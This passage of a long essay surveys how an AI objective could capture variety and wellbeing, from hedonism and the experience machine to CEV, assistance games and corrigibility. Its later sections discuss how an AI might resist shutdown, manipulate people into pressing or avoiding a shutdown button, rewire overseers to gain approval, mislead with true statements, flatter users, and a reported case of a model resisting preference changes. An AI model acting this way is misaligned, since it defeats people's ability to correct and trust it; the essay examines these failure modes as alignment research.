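If Unification is true, a universe full of identical blissful minds contains only one blissful experience, so the AI would have to make the minds differ to raise its score. But it would presumably be enough for each mind to see a slightly different shade of blue, which is not the kind of variety people care about.

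Bostrom argues for Duplication. Suppose somebody is about to copy a brain in severe pain. On Unification, the copy would add no pain, so a hedonist would have no objection to making it. Torturing someone would also be harmless if an exact duplicate of the resulting brain state already existed somewhere. Such a duplicate may well exist, because if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks the evidence suggests, chance processes will produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Unification would then imply that nobody can cause new pain or pleasure.

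His other argument is that Unification would remove our reason to trust measurements. In an infinite universe, some unlucky observers measure the cosmic background radiation at 3.1 kelvin although it is really 2.7. We trust our reading of 2.7 because far more observers get the right answer than the wrong one. Unification counts each possible experience once, however many brains have it, so the right answers would no longer outnumber the wrong ones.

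Arnold Zuboff was the only explicit defender of Unification that Bostrom found. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving identical inputs, while surgeons swap their matter piece by piece. He argues that if you are one of these brains, you end up on the other side without having moved, so you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience throughout, whichever brain we decide to call yours.

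His case seems strong, particularly the example of copied pain. But Duplication is only a claim about how many experiences there are. Someone could accept that there are two experiences and still think a second identical bliss adds less value than the first. They would then have to decide whether a second identical agony is also less bad, and few people would want to say that it is. They could discount repeated bliss and count repeated pain in full, but then something other than felt quality would affect an experience's value, which hedonism denies.

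Counting copies also creates a problem for the single-property objective. Bostrom assumes that a suitable computer program would be conscious, and imagines slicing lengthwise through the wires of a computer running one. Once an insulating sheet completely separates the halves, they form two computers that could run independently, and on Duplication there are two experiences. If the sheet leaks, or the components work only with some probability, he thinks there can be a fractional number of experiences, such as 0.85 of one, though the mind in question would notice no difference.

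An AI maximising total pleasure could therefore double its score by inserting insulation into its own hardware. Whether this did any good would depend on whether Bostrom is right. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists similar open questions, including whether to measure the length of an experience by the clock or by how long it seems. A designer who wants only to maximise felt quality has to answer these questions before the formula has a definite meaning.

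### What could still run out

Bostrom's later book *Deep Utopia* (2024) supposes that everything about AI goes well. Machines do all the necessary work, and people can reshape human nature as they please. Felt boredom is then easy to abolish. *Book Review*, a post about the book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, concludes that the worry becomes that people might feel fascinated and fulfilled by things that don't deserve it, rather than that they would feel bored or that life would feel meaningless.

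Bostrom therefore distinguishes the feeling of boredom from interestingness, meaning how varied and worth attending to a life is, regardless of how the person living it feels. Adjusting someone's brain can make her delight in staring at a wall, but it doesn't make the wall more interesting. Interestingness might also run out. An AI could write good novels faster than anyone could read them, but over a billion years a reader might exhaust all the kinds of novel that differ in ways that matter.

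Bostrom is unsure whether this would happen, and suggests that people could adjust their criteria and learn to draw finer distinctions. This could be harmless, as when a wine taster learns to tell apart the wines of two neighbouring vineyards and so notices a difference that was always there. But if people relax their standards whenever they run short of interesting things, that is close to removing their boredom.

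Bostrom also doubts that we should want as much interestingness as possible. If interestingness is measured by how much of a person's world something changes, his lecture on utopia is far less interesting than the toy xylophone she got on her first birthday. By that measure, her life has been getting less interesting ever since, but few adults would trade places with a one-year-old to reverse the decline. A world that had stopped progressing need not be monotonous. Bostrom compares it to a kaleidoscope, which follows fixed rules but keeps producing new patterns.

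Some pleasures stay good when repeated. A person might get everything she can out of Shakespeare in a few decades, but Bostrom points out that her 162,330th cup of tea, on her 200th birthday, may be as good as one she drank a century earlier. This helps the hedonist, because it shows that some ordinary pleasures last without novelty or engineering. It gives less support to the endless replay, since tea probably stays good because the drinker does other things between cups.

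Bostrom takes pleasure more seriously than most critics of hedonism do, but he is not a strict hedonist. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview, he suggests that raw pleasure may be the most important thing in utopia. He would add what he calls experience texture, such as taking pleasure in beauty or in understanding a truth, and artificial purposes, such as getting a golf ball into a hole without carrying it there. He also suspects that urgent problems now hide quieter values, such as honouring one's ancestors. If he is right, an AI that maximised pleasure would achieve the most important value but miss the others.

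### The experience machine

The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which he described in 1974 and again in 1989. In the later version, the machine can give you any experiences you like for the rest of your life, such as writing a great poem or falling in love, and you would not remember having plugged in. Friendly beings from another galaxy run the machines and offer them to everyone, so nobody needs you to stay behind. If only feelings mattered, you should accept. Nozick expected most people to refuse.

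People's refusal to enter the machine is evidence against hedonism, but it doesn't prove hedonism false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the argument as an inference to the best explanation, in which contact with reality matters to most people and the best explanation is that it really is valuable. The argument is weaker if people refuse for other reasons, such as a worry that the machine will break, which the thought experiment rules out. Guido Löhr found in 2018 that 46 percent of the philosophers who chose reality had misimagined the case in a way like this, compared with 39 percent of non-philosophers.

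Another explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (de Brigard, 2010) tested this by reversing the choice. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's account, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard told some students that they were really prisoners in a maximum security jail, and others that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Each version went to 24 students.

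The prison version is less informative, because a hedonist would also stay in the machine to avoid prison. In the Monaco version, leaving offered both contact with reality and more pleasure, but half of the students chose to stay. Neither hedonism nor a love of reality explains that choice, but attachment to the life they knew does. This attachment may be reasonable, since leaving would have meant losing everybody they had ever met.

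De Brigard's design also reverses the bias without removing it, since the machine is now the status quo. Dan Weijers tried to remove it in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). He asked people to choose what is best for a stranger called Boris, ignoring everyone else. Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and has had nearly all his best experiences in the machine.

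Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, saw a different problem. Boris gets far more pleasure in the machine, so people may have chosen it for him while also thinking that reality has some value. Rowland repeated the survey but specified that Boris would be equally happy either way. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, reported two new surveys in which American adults chose for themselves rather than for Boris. In one survey's scenario, all their family and friends had already moved into machines.

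| Study | Choice | People asked | Preferred the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers (2013) | Nozick's machine, for oneself | 79 | 16% |
| Weijers (2013) | Boris, happier in the machine | 82 | 54.5% |
| de Brigard | Staying in, or prison | 24 | 87% |
| de Brigard | Staying in, or wealth in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Rowland | Boris, equally happy either way | 81 | 10% |
| Weijers (2018) | A machine for oneself | 140 | 42% |
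| Weijers (2018) | The same, with family and friends in theirs | 101 | 68% |

Status quo bias explains some of the refusal, but less than one might infer from the jump from 16 to 54.5 percent. Weijers changed the scenario in stages. Cleaning up the story raised the share choosing the machine by about 16 percentage points, choosing for a stranger added 12, and giving the stranger a life split between machine and reality added another 12. Only the last stage isolates the effect of the status quo, though choosing for a stranger may also reduce that effect. With 82 people, 54.5 percent is too close to an even split to show that most people favour the machine. Weijers concluded that the Boris case gives no strong evidence for or against theories that only mental states matter. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still thinks that status quo bias and risk aversion undermine Nozick's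 argument.

People's answers also depend heavily on the wording. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that 29 percent of people would accept the machine, while 53 percent would accept a pill instead. The pill changes how people feel but leaves them in the real world, so many who refused the machine may not object to artificial pleasure itself.

Rowland's result is the hardest for a hedonist to explain away. When pleasure was equal, 73 of 81 people chose reality for Boris. Rowland did not offer "it makes no difference" as an answer, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards this as a serious mistake. But he asked people to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Most wrote that reality matters in itself.

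Critics also raise what they call the freebie problem. Boris gives up nothing for reality in this version, so even someone nearly certain of hedonism should choose it in case hedonism is wrong. The survey therefore shows that people give reality some weight, but not how much.

The same reasoning applies to whoever writes an AI's objective. Suppose a varied future contains 1 percent less pleasure than a repetitive one. If hedonism is true, the varied future is worth 0.99 and the repetitive one 1. If hedonism is false, suppose they are worth 0.9 and 0.05. A designer who wants the highest expected value should then choose variety if she thinks there is at least a 1.2 percent chance that hedonism is false. If variety halved the pleasure, that chance would have to be at least about 37 percent. These figures assume that we can put the two theories on one scale, which many philosophers question,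 but they suggest that even a confident hedonist should choose variety when it sacrifices little pleasure.

The 26-point rise in Weijers's later surveys may show that people valued reality mostly for the people in it. But staying out would also be lonely with everyone they love gone, so a hedonist would predict the same rise.

None of these machines tests the value of novelty. Weijers described his as an unpredictable roller-coaster, more varied than ordinary life, so the 42 percent who accepted it were accepting a varied life. A 2021 study by K. Inglis comes closer. She described a future in which every sentient being is plugged into a machine that gives constant pure pleasure, like an endless heroin high, with no simulated world. Only 5.3 percent of her participants, at a Chinese university, called this a good future that we should try to achieve. Some of them may have imagined that it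 would get boring, although the description rules that out. Inglis also asked about the future of every sentient being, so their answers may reflect what they thought was right more than what they thought was good for each person in the machine.

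## The view that an AI can learn values nobody writes down

A designer who includes variety in an AI's objective still has to convey what variety is, and a hedonist has to convey what feeling good is. Many researchers would rather have the AI learn these things from people. Most children can soon tell when a story is boring its listeners, even though nobody has given them a definition of boredom.

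### Hibbard's proposal and the smiley faces

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison made an early proposal of this kind in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). He distrusted written laws for AI because laws are ambiguous, and he pictured a superintelligent lawyer searching them for loopholes. Instead, he suggested that a fairly simple machine first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Its designers would then build what it had learned into a more intelligent machine as innate emotions, so that human happiness would reinforce the second machine's recent behaviour and unhappiness would discourage it. The second machine would also learn to predict future happiness and act on its predictions.

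Hibbard saw some of the dangers. Maximising average happiness might reward the machine for letting unhappy people die, so he wanted it to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children. He also worried about a machine that wanted human company, because people sometimes want to be left alone. He suggested rewarding the machine when people wanted to be with it, so that it would try to attract them without imposing itself. This protects people from coercion, but the machine would still gain by making people want its company, much as a streaming service gains by making its customers want another episode.

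Yudkowsky objected on a public mailing list that a euphoric drug would satisfy the goal, and so would quintillions of microscopic mannequins. Hibbard (2003) quoted and answered this objection on the same list. In the better-known version, from a book chapter Yudkowsky was drafting in 2006, the AI fills the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, found this contradictory because it assumes an AI clever enough to take over the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face. Even simple neural networks can learn to tell them apart.

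Yudkowsky (2006) replied by email that "The AI *is* the code." A programmer who reads a faulty instruction can see what its author meant and fix it. But an AI whose objective is the output of a smile detector has no separate goal of doing what the programmers meant. It can distinguish a molecular smiley face from a human face, but its behavior depends on whether its objective counts the smiley face as a smile.

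His essay *Magical Categories* explains why the training data may not settle this. Suppose the data contain three smiles, labelled positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. These labels fit a concept that covers only human smiles, but they fit one that also covers molecular smiley faces equally well, since no smiley face was among the examples. Which concept the AI learns depends on how it generalises. While it is weak, it can only produce smiles by pleasing people, so both concepts lead to the same behaviour, and the programmers see nothing to correct.

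The essay also points out that new cases can raise questions nobody had to consider before. An AI could not learn from pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece whether it is murder to switch off the life support of a patient with severe brain damage, because nobody then was on life support. Similarly, an AI could not learn from thousands of labelled examples of lively dinners and tedious meetings how to classify a man whose brain it has altered so that the same dinner fascinates him every night.

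Hibbard was right that the smiley faces are a poor example. Image classifiers can tell them from human faces, and a designer who heard about the problem could add them to the negative examples. In a message that Yudkowsky quotes in a later email, Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky relied on systems that fail trivially instead of demonstrating a general problem.

Yudkowsky was right that an AI's ability to tell two things apart does not determine which one it pursues. He also noted that Hibbard's plan would fail even if the AI and Hibbard had exactly the same concept of a smile, because a powerful enough AI could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. A better smile detector would not prevent this, because these would be real smiles.

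Hibbard later accepted a version of this criticism. By 2008 he had replaced smiles with long-term life satisfaction, which is much closer to what people want. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) concedes that the AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy, and adds that this makes the argument about smiley faces moot. His concession matters for boredom because removing a person's restlessness may take much less effort than supplying endless variety.

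### Checking with the programmers

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), Richard Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College, sides with Hibbard. He suggests that the AI could contain checking code, which compares its plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called such code an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore finds this odd, and asks why an AI that has to check before it acts would rewire their brains before checking.

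The answer depends on how the designers write the check. If the AI must get the programmers' approval before doing anything significant, rewiring them to approve would itself break the rule. But if the AI's goal is to get as much approval as possible, rewiring them is one way to achieve it. Loosemore's question is a good reason to write the check as a constraint, though the designers would still have to say which actions count as significant. For example, an AI might choose a person's music, then her meals, then her friends, without ever taking a step that seemed to need permission.

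Loosemore argues more broadly that the disaster scenarios rely on what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. In his view, an intelligent system would know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities uncertain and its reasoning sometimes wrong. If its programmers told it that the plan to put everyone on a dopamine drip must be a mistake, it would be strange for it to reply that it doesn't care. He thinks such a system would be incoherent. He thinks a more realistic AI would balance many weak constraints at once, much as a human brain does, so no single mistaken goal statement could ruin everything.

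This is plausible for mistakes about facts, such as thinking that people enjoy the drip. But an AI whose objective gives people's objections no weight, like one that does not value novelty, has no reason to doubt its goal, however humble it is about its beliefs. A commenter on an online version of Loosemore's paper adds that the scenarios are only illustrations, and that guarding against each one helps little if there are many more that nobody has thought of.

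The lesson may be that an AI's objective should leave it uncertain about what people want. If its goal were "whatever these people really want", it would have a reason to listen to their objections, because those are evidence of what they want. Two proposals try to make this goal precise. In one, the AI works out what people would want under better conditions, and in the other, it learns from what they do now.

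### Coherent extrapolated volition

In the 2004 paper *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is to have box A, from his volition, which is to have box B.

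In outline, the proposal has the AI build a detailed model of each person. The AI then changes the model in ways that person would endorse, for example by correcting false beliefs or giving her time to think, and sees what the changed person would want. Next, it estimates how reliable the result is. Yudkowsky names three sources of trouble: the extrapolation may come out in many different ways (spread), the person's wishes may contradict each other (muddle), or the result may be so far from her present views that she would struggle to understand it (distance). Finally, the AI compares people and acts only where their wishes agree strongly enough. Stopping the AI from doing something should take less agreement than making it act.

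On this view, nobody has to decide in advance how much novelty a human life should contain. When a woman rewatches one television series every night, the AI would try to work out what she would want if she knew how much she would enjoy other things, were well rested, and had thought about how she wants to spend her evenings. She might want something new, or she might say that she has seen plenty of new programmes and prefers this one.

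The proposal also handles the case that Hibbard's could not. The AI consults what people would want before it changes them, so altering the woman's brain until she approves of the alteration does not help it meet its goal. If most people would be horrified by a future of one repeated experience, even after learning all about it, the AI would not create that future.

It is much less clear what the AI should do if people still disagree after reflection. Carlsmith's friends who endorse endlessly repeated bliss might still do so, and other people might still find it horrifying. Without agreement, the AI would not act on the question, which would leave both groups free but might leave some people worse off than they could be.

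The result also depends on how the AI extrapolates. Suppose the woman would come to love experimental theatre if she met a certain teacher, but would come to love meditation and lose all interest in novelty if she went on a certain retreat. She endorses learning more in general, but may have no view about which experience should come first. Yudkowsky proposes extrapolating in the way people would want, which helps only if they have preferences about how it is done. Nobody knows how to run the procedure, and Yudkowsky did not present it as a design ready to build. It is best understood as an account of what a successful AI would aim at.

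### Assistance games

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a proposal that is closer to existing engineering. It has three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues had turned this into mathematics in a 2016 paper, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and such models are now called assistance games. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot has only a probability distribution over the possible values of θ. As the robot watches what she does,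 it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and at each step it chooses the action with the highest expected reward. It may also learn by asking her or by trying something cautiously.

Take the woman with the series again. Let one value of θ mean that she loves her routine, and let the other mean that she wants variety but is stuck in a habit. An AI can start the next episode, start a new film, or ask her. Suppose these are worth the following to her:

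| AI's action | She loves the routine | She is stuck in a habit |
|---|---|---|
| Start the next episode | 10 | 2 |
| Start a new film | 3 | 9 |
| Ask, then do as she says | 9 | 8 |

Asking her lowers the value by one point because she is tired. If the two possibilities are equally likely, starting either programme without asking has an expected value of 6, and asking has an expected value of 8.5. The AI should ask as long as the probability that she loves her routine is between 1/7 and 6/7. Outside that range, it is confident enough to choose without asking.

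This approach is attractive partly because the AI's uncertainty about its goal gives it a reason to consult people, without a separate rule telling it to. An AI that was certain of a mistaken goal would have no reason to ask. Uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to avoid drastic changes that would be terrible on one of the possibilities it has not ruled out.

The designers must still include the possibilities that matter in θ, because evidence can't raise the probability of a preference that θ leaves out. If θ covers only how much the woman enjoys each programme, the AI will never learn that she also wants to choose for herself. The designers also need a model of how people's behaviour depends on what they want, which is harder to provide.

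Suppose the AI assumes that a woman who loves her routine would put the series on with probability 0.95 each night, and one stuck in a habit would do so with probability 0.90. If it starts out thinking both equally likely and treats the nights as independent, 34 evenings of the series will raise the probability that she loves her routine above 6/7, and it will stop asking. If it swaps the two numbers because it assumes that habit is the stronger force, the same 34 evenings will convince it that she is stuck.

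### Preferences or mistakes

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that no amount of data about behaviour alone can reveal which assumption is right (*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*).

They describe a person by two parts. A reward function R represents what she wants. A planner p represents how she gets from wants to actions, including all her biases, habits and lapses. Together they produce her policy π, which specifies what she would do in every situation:

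p(R) = π

An observer sees at most π, and has to work out both p and R. If people always chose what was best for them, p would be known and R could be narrowed down. But people make mistakes, and then almost any R will fit, given a suitable p. These four explanations agree about everything the woman does:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| This series every night | Picks what she likes best | Start the next episode |
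| Something new most nights | Falls back on habit when tired | Suggest a film |
| Nothing in particular | Presses play by reflex | Nothing |
| Never to see it again | Always picks what she likes least | Hide the series |

Watching her for longer does not help, because each explanation can fit her behaviour in every situation, including ones the AI has not yet seen. Asking her does not help either, because her answer is also behaviour, and to interpret it the AI needs to know how her answers relate to what she wants. If she says "I really ought to watch something else", she may sincerely wish to, or she may only be saying the sort of thing people say about television.

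Some of these explanations seem absurd, and scientists usually reject absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference does not help much here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. "She wants nothing and just does π" is scarcely longer than a description of π itself, and so is "she wants to do exactly π, and does it". Reversing both parts, so that she wants the opposite and pursues it perversely, also adds almost nothing to the length. An account of her real wishes and weaknesses contains more information, because it also has to specify where the line between them falls. A preference for simplicity may therefore favour the absurd explanations over the true one.

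The result still allows that someone could learn what the woman wants. Her sister could probably tell by noticing whether she sighs or hums along when the opening titles come on. But the sister would be assuming that sighing indicates displeasure, that people regret mistakes more often than successes, and that what people say after a good night's sleep is a better guide than what they do at midnight. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They are partly about what should count as a person's preference, and an observer can't learn them from observation without already having some of them.

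*Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) describes a related difficulty for the machine, which seems to need a further standard to judge one supposedly final value against another. In the assistance game, the designers supply that standard by fixing the aim of satisfying human preferences, and the AI learns only what those preferences are. The designers still have to specify a value, but they specify how to tell what a person wants instead of specifying that variety is good.

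To handle boredom, the AI must distinguish repetition that a person prefers from repetition that is a mistake. If it treats repetition as a preference whenever a person keeps choosing it, people with strong habits will get the monotonous lives that Yudkowsky fears. If it treats repetition as a mistake, it will pester a contented man to give up the walk he has taken for forty years.

### What language models absorb from human writing

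Large language models may already have the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann found missing. In novels, advice columns and diaries, people often distinguish what they wanted from what they did. A model trained to predict this writing has learned that someone who sighs at the opening titles probably wants a change.

Matthew Barnett makes a more general version of this argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), which addresses Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He distinguishes between an AI understanding human values, giving people an explicit function that reports how good any outcome is, and caring about those values, meaning that it acts to realise them. MIRI called providing such a function solving the value identification problem. Barnett agrees that MIRI never doubted that an AI could understand human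 values, and always thought it would be hard to make one care about them. He argues that MIRI also expected value identification to be hard, and that GPT-4, released in 2023, showed it to be easier than expected.

GPT-4 usually followed both the wording of an instruction and the intention behind it, and gave reasonable answers to questions about right and wrong. It also reported its judgments in a form people could read, which a silent or deceptive AI would not do even if it understood human values. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as a "human value function" about as good as an ordinary person's judgment. He concluded that AI must learn human values because they are complex, but that their complexity is little evidence of how hard the learning will be.

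He seems right about the woman who asked for a happy life. If she asked a current language model to plan one, it would probably suggest friends, exercise, new interests and work she had chosen herself, even if she didn't mention variety or autonomy. The essays that predicted a literal-minded genie gave readers little reason to expect this.

Whether average human judgment is good enough depends on what people use it for. Some critics want more than that, and Barnett replies that Yudkowsky's story of the burning building only requires the judgments an ordinary person would make. He treats coherent extrapolated volition as an aspiration for an ideal world, not as the minimum needed to avoid extinction. This is a fair reading of the story. But Goodhart's law applies to an ordinary person's judgment too, once a superintelligence searches billions of possible futures for the one she will rate highest.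 She may approve a description of one perfect evening, and approve it again each of the thousand times she is shown it, unless somebody asks her to judge the whole life made up of those evenings.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Heylighen argues that it does not apply to language models, because their knowledge and values come from the same process. He also thinks that language models avoid searching through every possible answer. A 500-word reply from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms, far too many to examine. A language model instead selects a few words at a time from those that would plausibly come next, and what is plausible reflects the values of the people who wrote the training text. If someone asks for the most productive paperclip factory, the model will give a plan involving wire and machinery,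 and Heylighen puts the chance that it proposes using human bodies at zero.

Selecting plausible continuations even provides a little variety. He notes that language models don't generally choose the most probable word, because the text would be extremely predictable and uninteresting. But engineers choose this setting, and it varies the wording of the text rather than what happens in people's lives.

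Heylighen gives a good reason to think that a system that imitates human writing won't produce bizarre plans by default. But saying there is zero chance of such plans is too strong a claim, since these systems can produce strange text and people have written plenty of it. His argument also weakens as developers train models to succeed at tasks, because that training rewards whatever works, including steps no human author would have taken. He grants that training by human feedback favours pleasing the user and regards sycophancy as a real danger. For example, a model may tell a lonely man that his fourteenth hour of conversation is time well spent because that answer is plausible and he wants to hear it.

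MIRI replies to such arguments that understanding a value is different from being moved by it. In its research agenda, which Barnett quotes, MIRI points out that people still use contraception after learning why evolution made sex pleasurable. A sufficiently intelligent AI could likewise know exactly what its designers intended and have no inclination to do it. Heylighen accepts part of this distinction, since he says that language models have acquired preferences rather than inherent values. He thinks that makes them safer, because their goals come from their users.

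In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares apply the point to friendly chatbots. Developers trained these systems until they said friendly things, so a chatbot's friendly words are weak evidence about what drives it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that one could doubt anybody in the same way. They say a colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

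They also reject the comparison with evolution and argue that you do get what you train for. Natural selection could shape people's motives only through their genes, which contain nothing that a person learns in life. Training adjusts all of a network's parameters directly, so it resembles how a brain learns. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

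This comparison is better than the one with evolution in one respect, because training acts directly on the system that produces the behaviour. But the child starts with a human brain, which is already much like its teachers' brains. The cookie example also makes the alternative sound more sinister than it has to be. A colleague may bring cookies because he likes being thanked, and that motive fits his behaviour as well as generosity does. He might stop if nobody noticed, without ever wishing anyone harm.

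If Barnett and his co-authors are right that training gives an AI the motives it rewards, much depends on what the training rewarded. Raters who compare single answers never see whether those answers lead to a monotonous life. Tests on trained models can show some of what an AI has learned this way, but only in situations researchers think to test.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI write about wellbeing and autonomy

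The companies that train these models do not rely entirely on what the models absorb. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating judgment and sound values to imposing strict rules. It does not define "good" or "ethical", and wants Claude to take such words in their ordinary sense. In case there is no single true ethics, it refers to the consensus that might emerge if humanity's moral traditions developed in ways their adherents would endorse. This resembles coherent extrapolated volition, but it guides a model's character and nobody expects Claude to compute it.

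Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as to what she wants at the moment, without being paternalistic. It also asks Claude to respect her autonomy, meaning her right to decide matters within her own life. Claude may voice a concern about how she wants something done, but should then help her do it her way. If she wants to do something legal that endangers only herself, Claude should generally lean towards her autonomy.

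Anthropic also writes that it does not want Claude to hold people's attention the way media optimised for engagement do. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone we return to because they add something to our lives and not out of compulsion. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and can reasonably let Claude write it. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it and also help them find other sources of support.

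The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on ranking instructions from OpenAI, developers and users by authority. Within those limits, the assistant should work out the user's underlying goals, point out where a request seems to conflict with them, and leave the decision to the user. OpenAI forbids the assistant to pursue aims of its own, such as raising the company's revenue, and tells it not to flatter people or steer them towards an agenda. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on users' ties to the real world to discourage the assistant from fostering isolation or emotional dependence on itself.

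Both companies therefore say that autonomy and wellbeing matter, and both reject the incentive that Hibbard's company-seeking machine would have. Neither tells its model how many repeated evenings are too many, or how to weigh a person's contentment against a narrowing life. If the woman asks for the next episode, either model should presumably just help her find it. If she mentions that she feels stuck, it might suggest a film as well. To decide whether a remark is a complaint or just a joke about her habits, the model has to make the same sort of assumption her sister makes, and it can get that assumption only from its training.

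Such a decision is fairly safe for a chatbot to make, since the woman can ignore its suggestion or close the window. The decision would be much more serious if an AI arranged her evenings without asking, because she might not get a chance to tell it that it had misunderstood her.

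## The view that people should keep steering

Some people think developers should make sure users can still overrule an AI however capable it becomes, instead of searching for values good enough to let a superintelligence run the world. If no AI optimises the whole future, nobody has to write down everything that makes a future good, and people can keep looking after the variety in their own lives.

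### Following instructions instead of optimising the future

Carlsmith defends this position in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He grants, for the sake of argument, that value fragility holds for an AI that pursues long-term outcomes and optimises extremely hard. But he doesn't think we should try to build an AI that we could trust to optimise in this way. Yudkowsky calls such an AI a sovereign, meaning one with values so good that people could safely let it shape the future without accepting their correction. Carlsmith points out that even a sovereign with perfect values would probably take over the world, since that would help it realise them. He would rather have AIs that follow instructions safely, and so never seize power or resist when people shut them down or change their goals.

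In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith summarised the older case for pessimism as "What if you forget about boredom?" The newer case is that training will give AIs strange, inhuman drives. He thinks both assume that an AI's motives have to be exactly right.

Carlsmith expects instruction-following to tolerate more error because it can rest on judging actions instead of outcomes. An AI that wanted as few lies as possible might tell one today to prevent five tomorrow. An honest person refuses to lie today, even if she can predict that refusing will lead her to tell five lies later. He wants an AI to treat instructions similarly and reject any action that doesn't follow them, even when obeying now means being switched off and never obeying again.

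Carlsmith's analogy is with software that recognises cats, which can classify unfamiliar photographs correctly even if it relies on features no person would use. But if you search for the image the software rates as most cat-like, small flaws in its concept of a cat matter much more. He thinks that rejecting forbidden actions is like recognising cats, and that optimising the future is like searching for the most cat-like image. An AI with a slightly odd idea of a good evening can still play the episode a woman asks for and stop when she tells it to.

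Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Carlsmith says he has seen arguments that value is fragile, but no comparable argument that a slightly wrong version of corrigibility would lead to a catastrophic grab for power. This is a fair challenge to the pessimists, though the lack of such an argument is weak evidence that corrigibility is robust.

Carlsmith also concedes that people will want some AIs to pursue long-term results, such as making money over ten years. Such an AI has a reason to get around its constraints. If its developers forbid lying, it might mislead people with true statements instead, a problem known as the nearest unblocked neighbour. It will also break the rule against lying when the stakes are high if the rule has too little weight, but too much weight may make the AI useless because it avoids anything that might count as a lie. Carlsmith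 still thinks relying on superintelligent AIs with alien drives is extremely dangerous. He places his hopes mainly in less capable systems that could help people find better methods.

### Whether a capable AI would accept correction

Yudkowsky and Soares had already answered much of this in the online supplement to their book, parts of which appear in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*. They call corrigibility "anti-natural" because solving hard problems involves finding ways around obstacles, and a person who wants to stop the AI is one. An AI is also more likely to achieve almost any goal if nobody changes that goal.

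The supplement illustrates the difficulty with a shutdown button. Let U₁ be a utility function that rewards following the user's instructions, and U₂ one that rewards shutting down cleanly. Pressing the button is supposed to switch the AI from U₁ to U₂. But while the AI acts on U₁, it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button, because it would no longer promote U₁ after the switch.

The designers could instead give the AI a single function V, which equals U₁ if nobody presses the button and U₂ if somebody does. If the AI expects 0.9 from carrying on and 0.6 from shutting down, it will try to keep people away from the button. If the designers rescale U₂ so that shutting down is also worth 0.9, the AI becomes indifferent to whether anyone presses it. But if the AI then suffers a setback and expects only 0.5 from carrying on, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps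 by frightening them.

MIRI ran workshops on this problem and nobody found a good solution. Yudkowsky and Soares now think the underlying problem was how an AI can learn preferences from people without going wrong. An AI might manipulate people into wanting things that are easy to supply. It might also predict what it would eventually learn about them, act on that prediction, and ignore them when they say it has made a mistake.

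The puzzle is serious for any AI that maximises a single utility function over outcomes. Carlsmith responds that a corrigible AI need not work this way and could refuse to block the button simply because it rejects that kind of action. A commenter on his essay doubts that this would last, because an AI working on a task would tend to treat an order to stop as an obstacle to finishing. They disagree largely about whether training can make an AI reliably follow a rule about actions when it is also very inventive in pursuing results.

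Experiments on existing models have not settled whether an AI would resist changes to its preferences. The supplement cites a 2024 result in which Claude 3 Opus did resist, as people had long predicted. A commenter replies that later work found equally capable models that did not behave this way, which suggests that resistance depends on more than capability. We can't infer much about a superintelligence from either finding.

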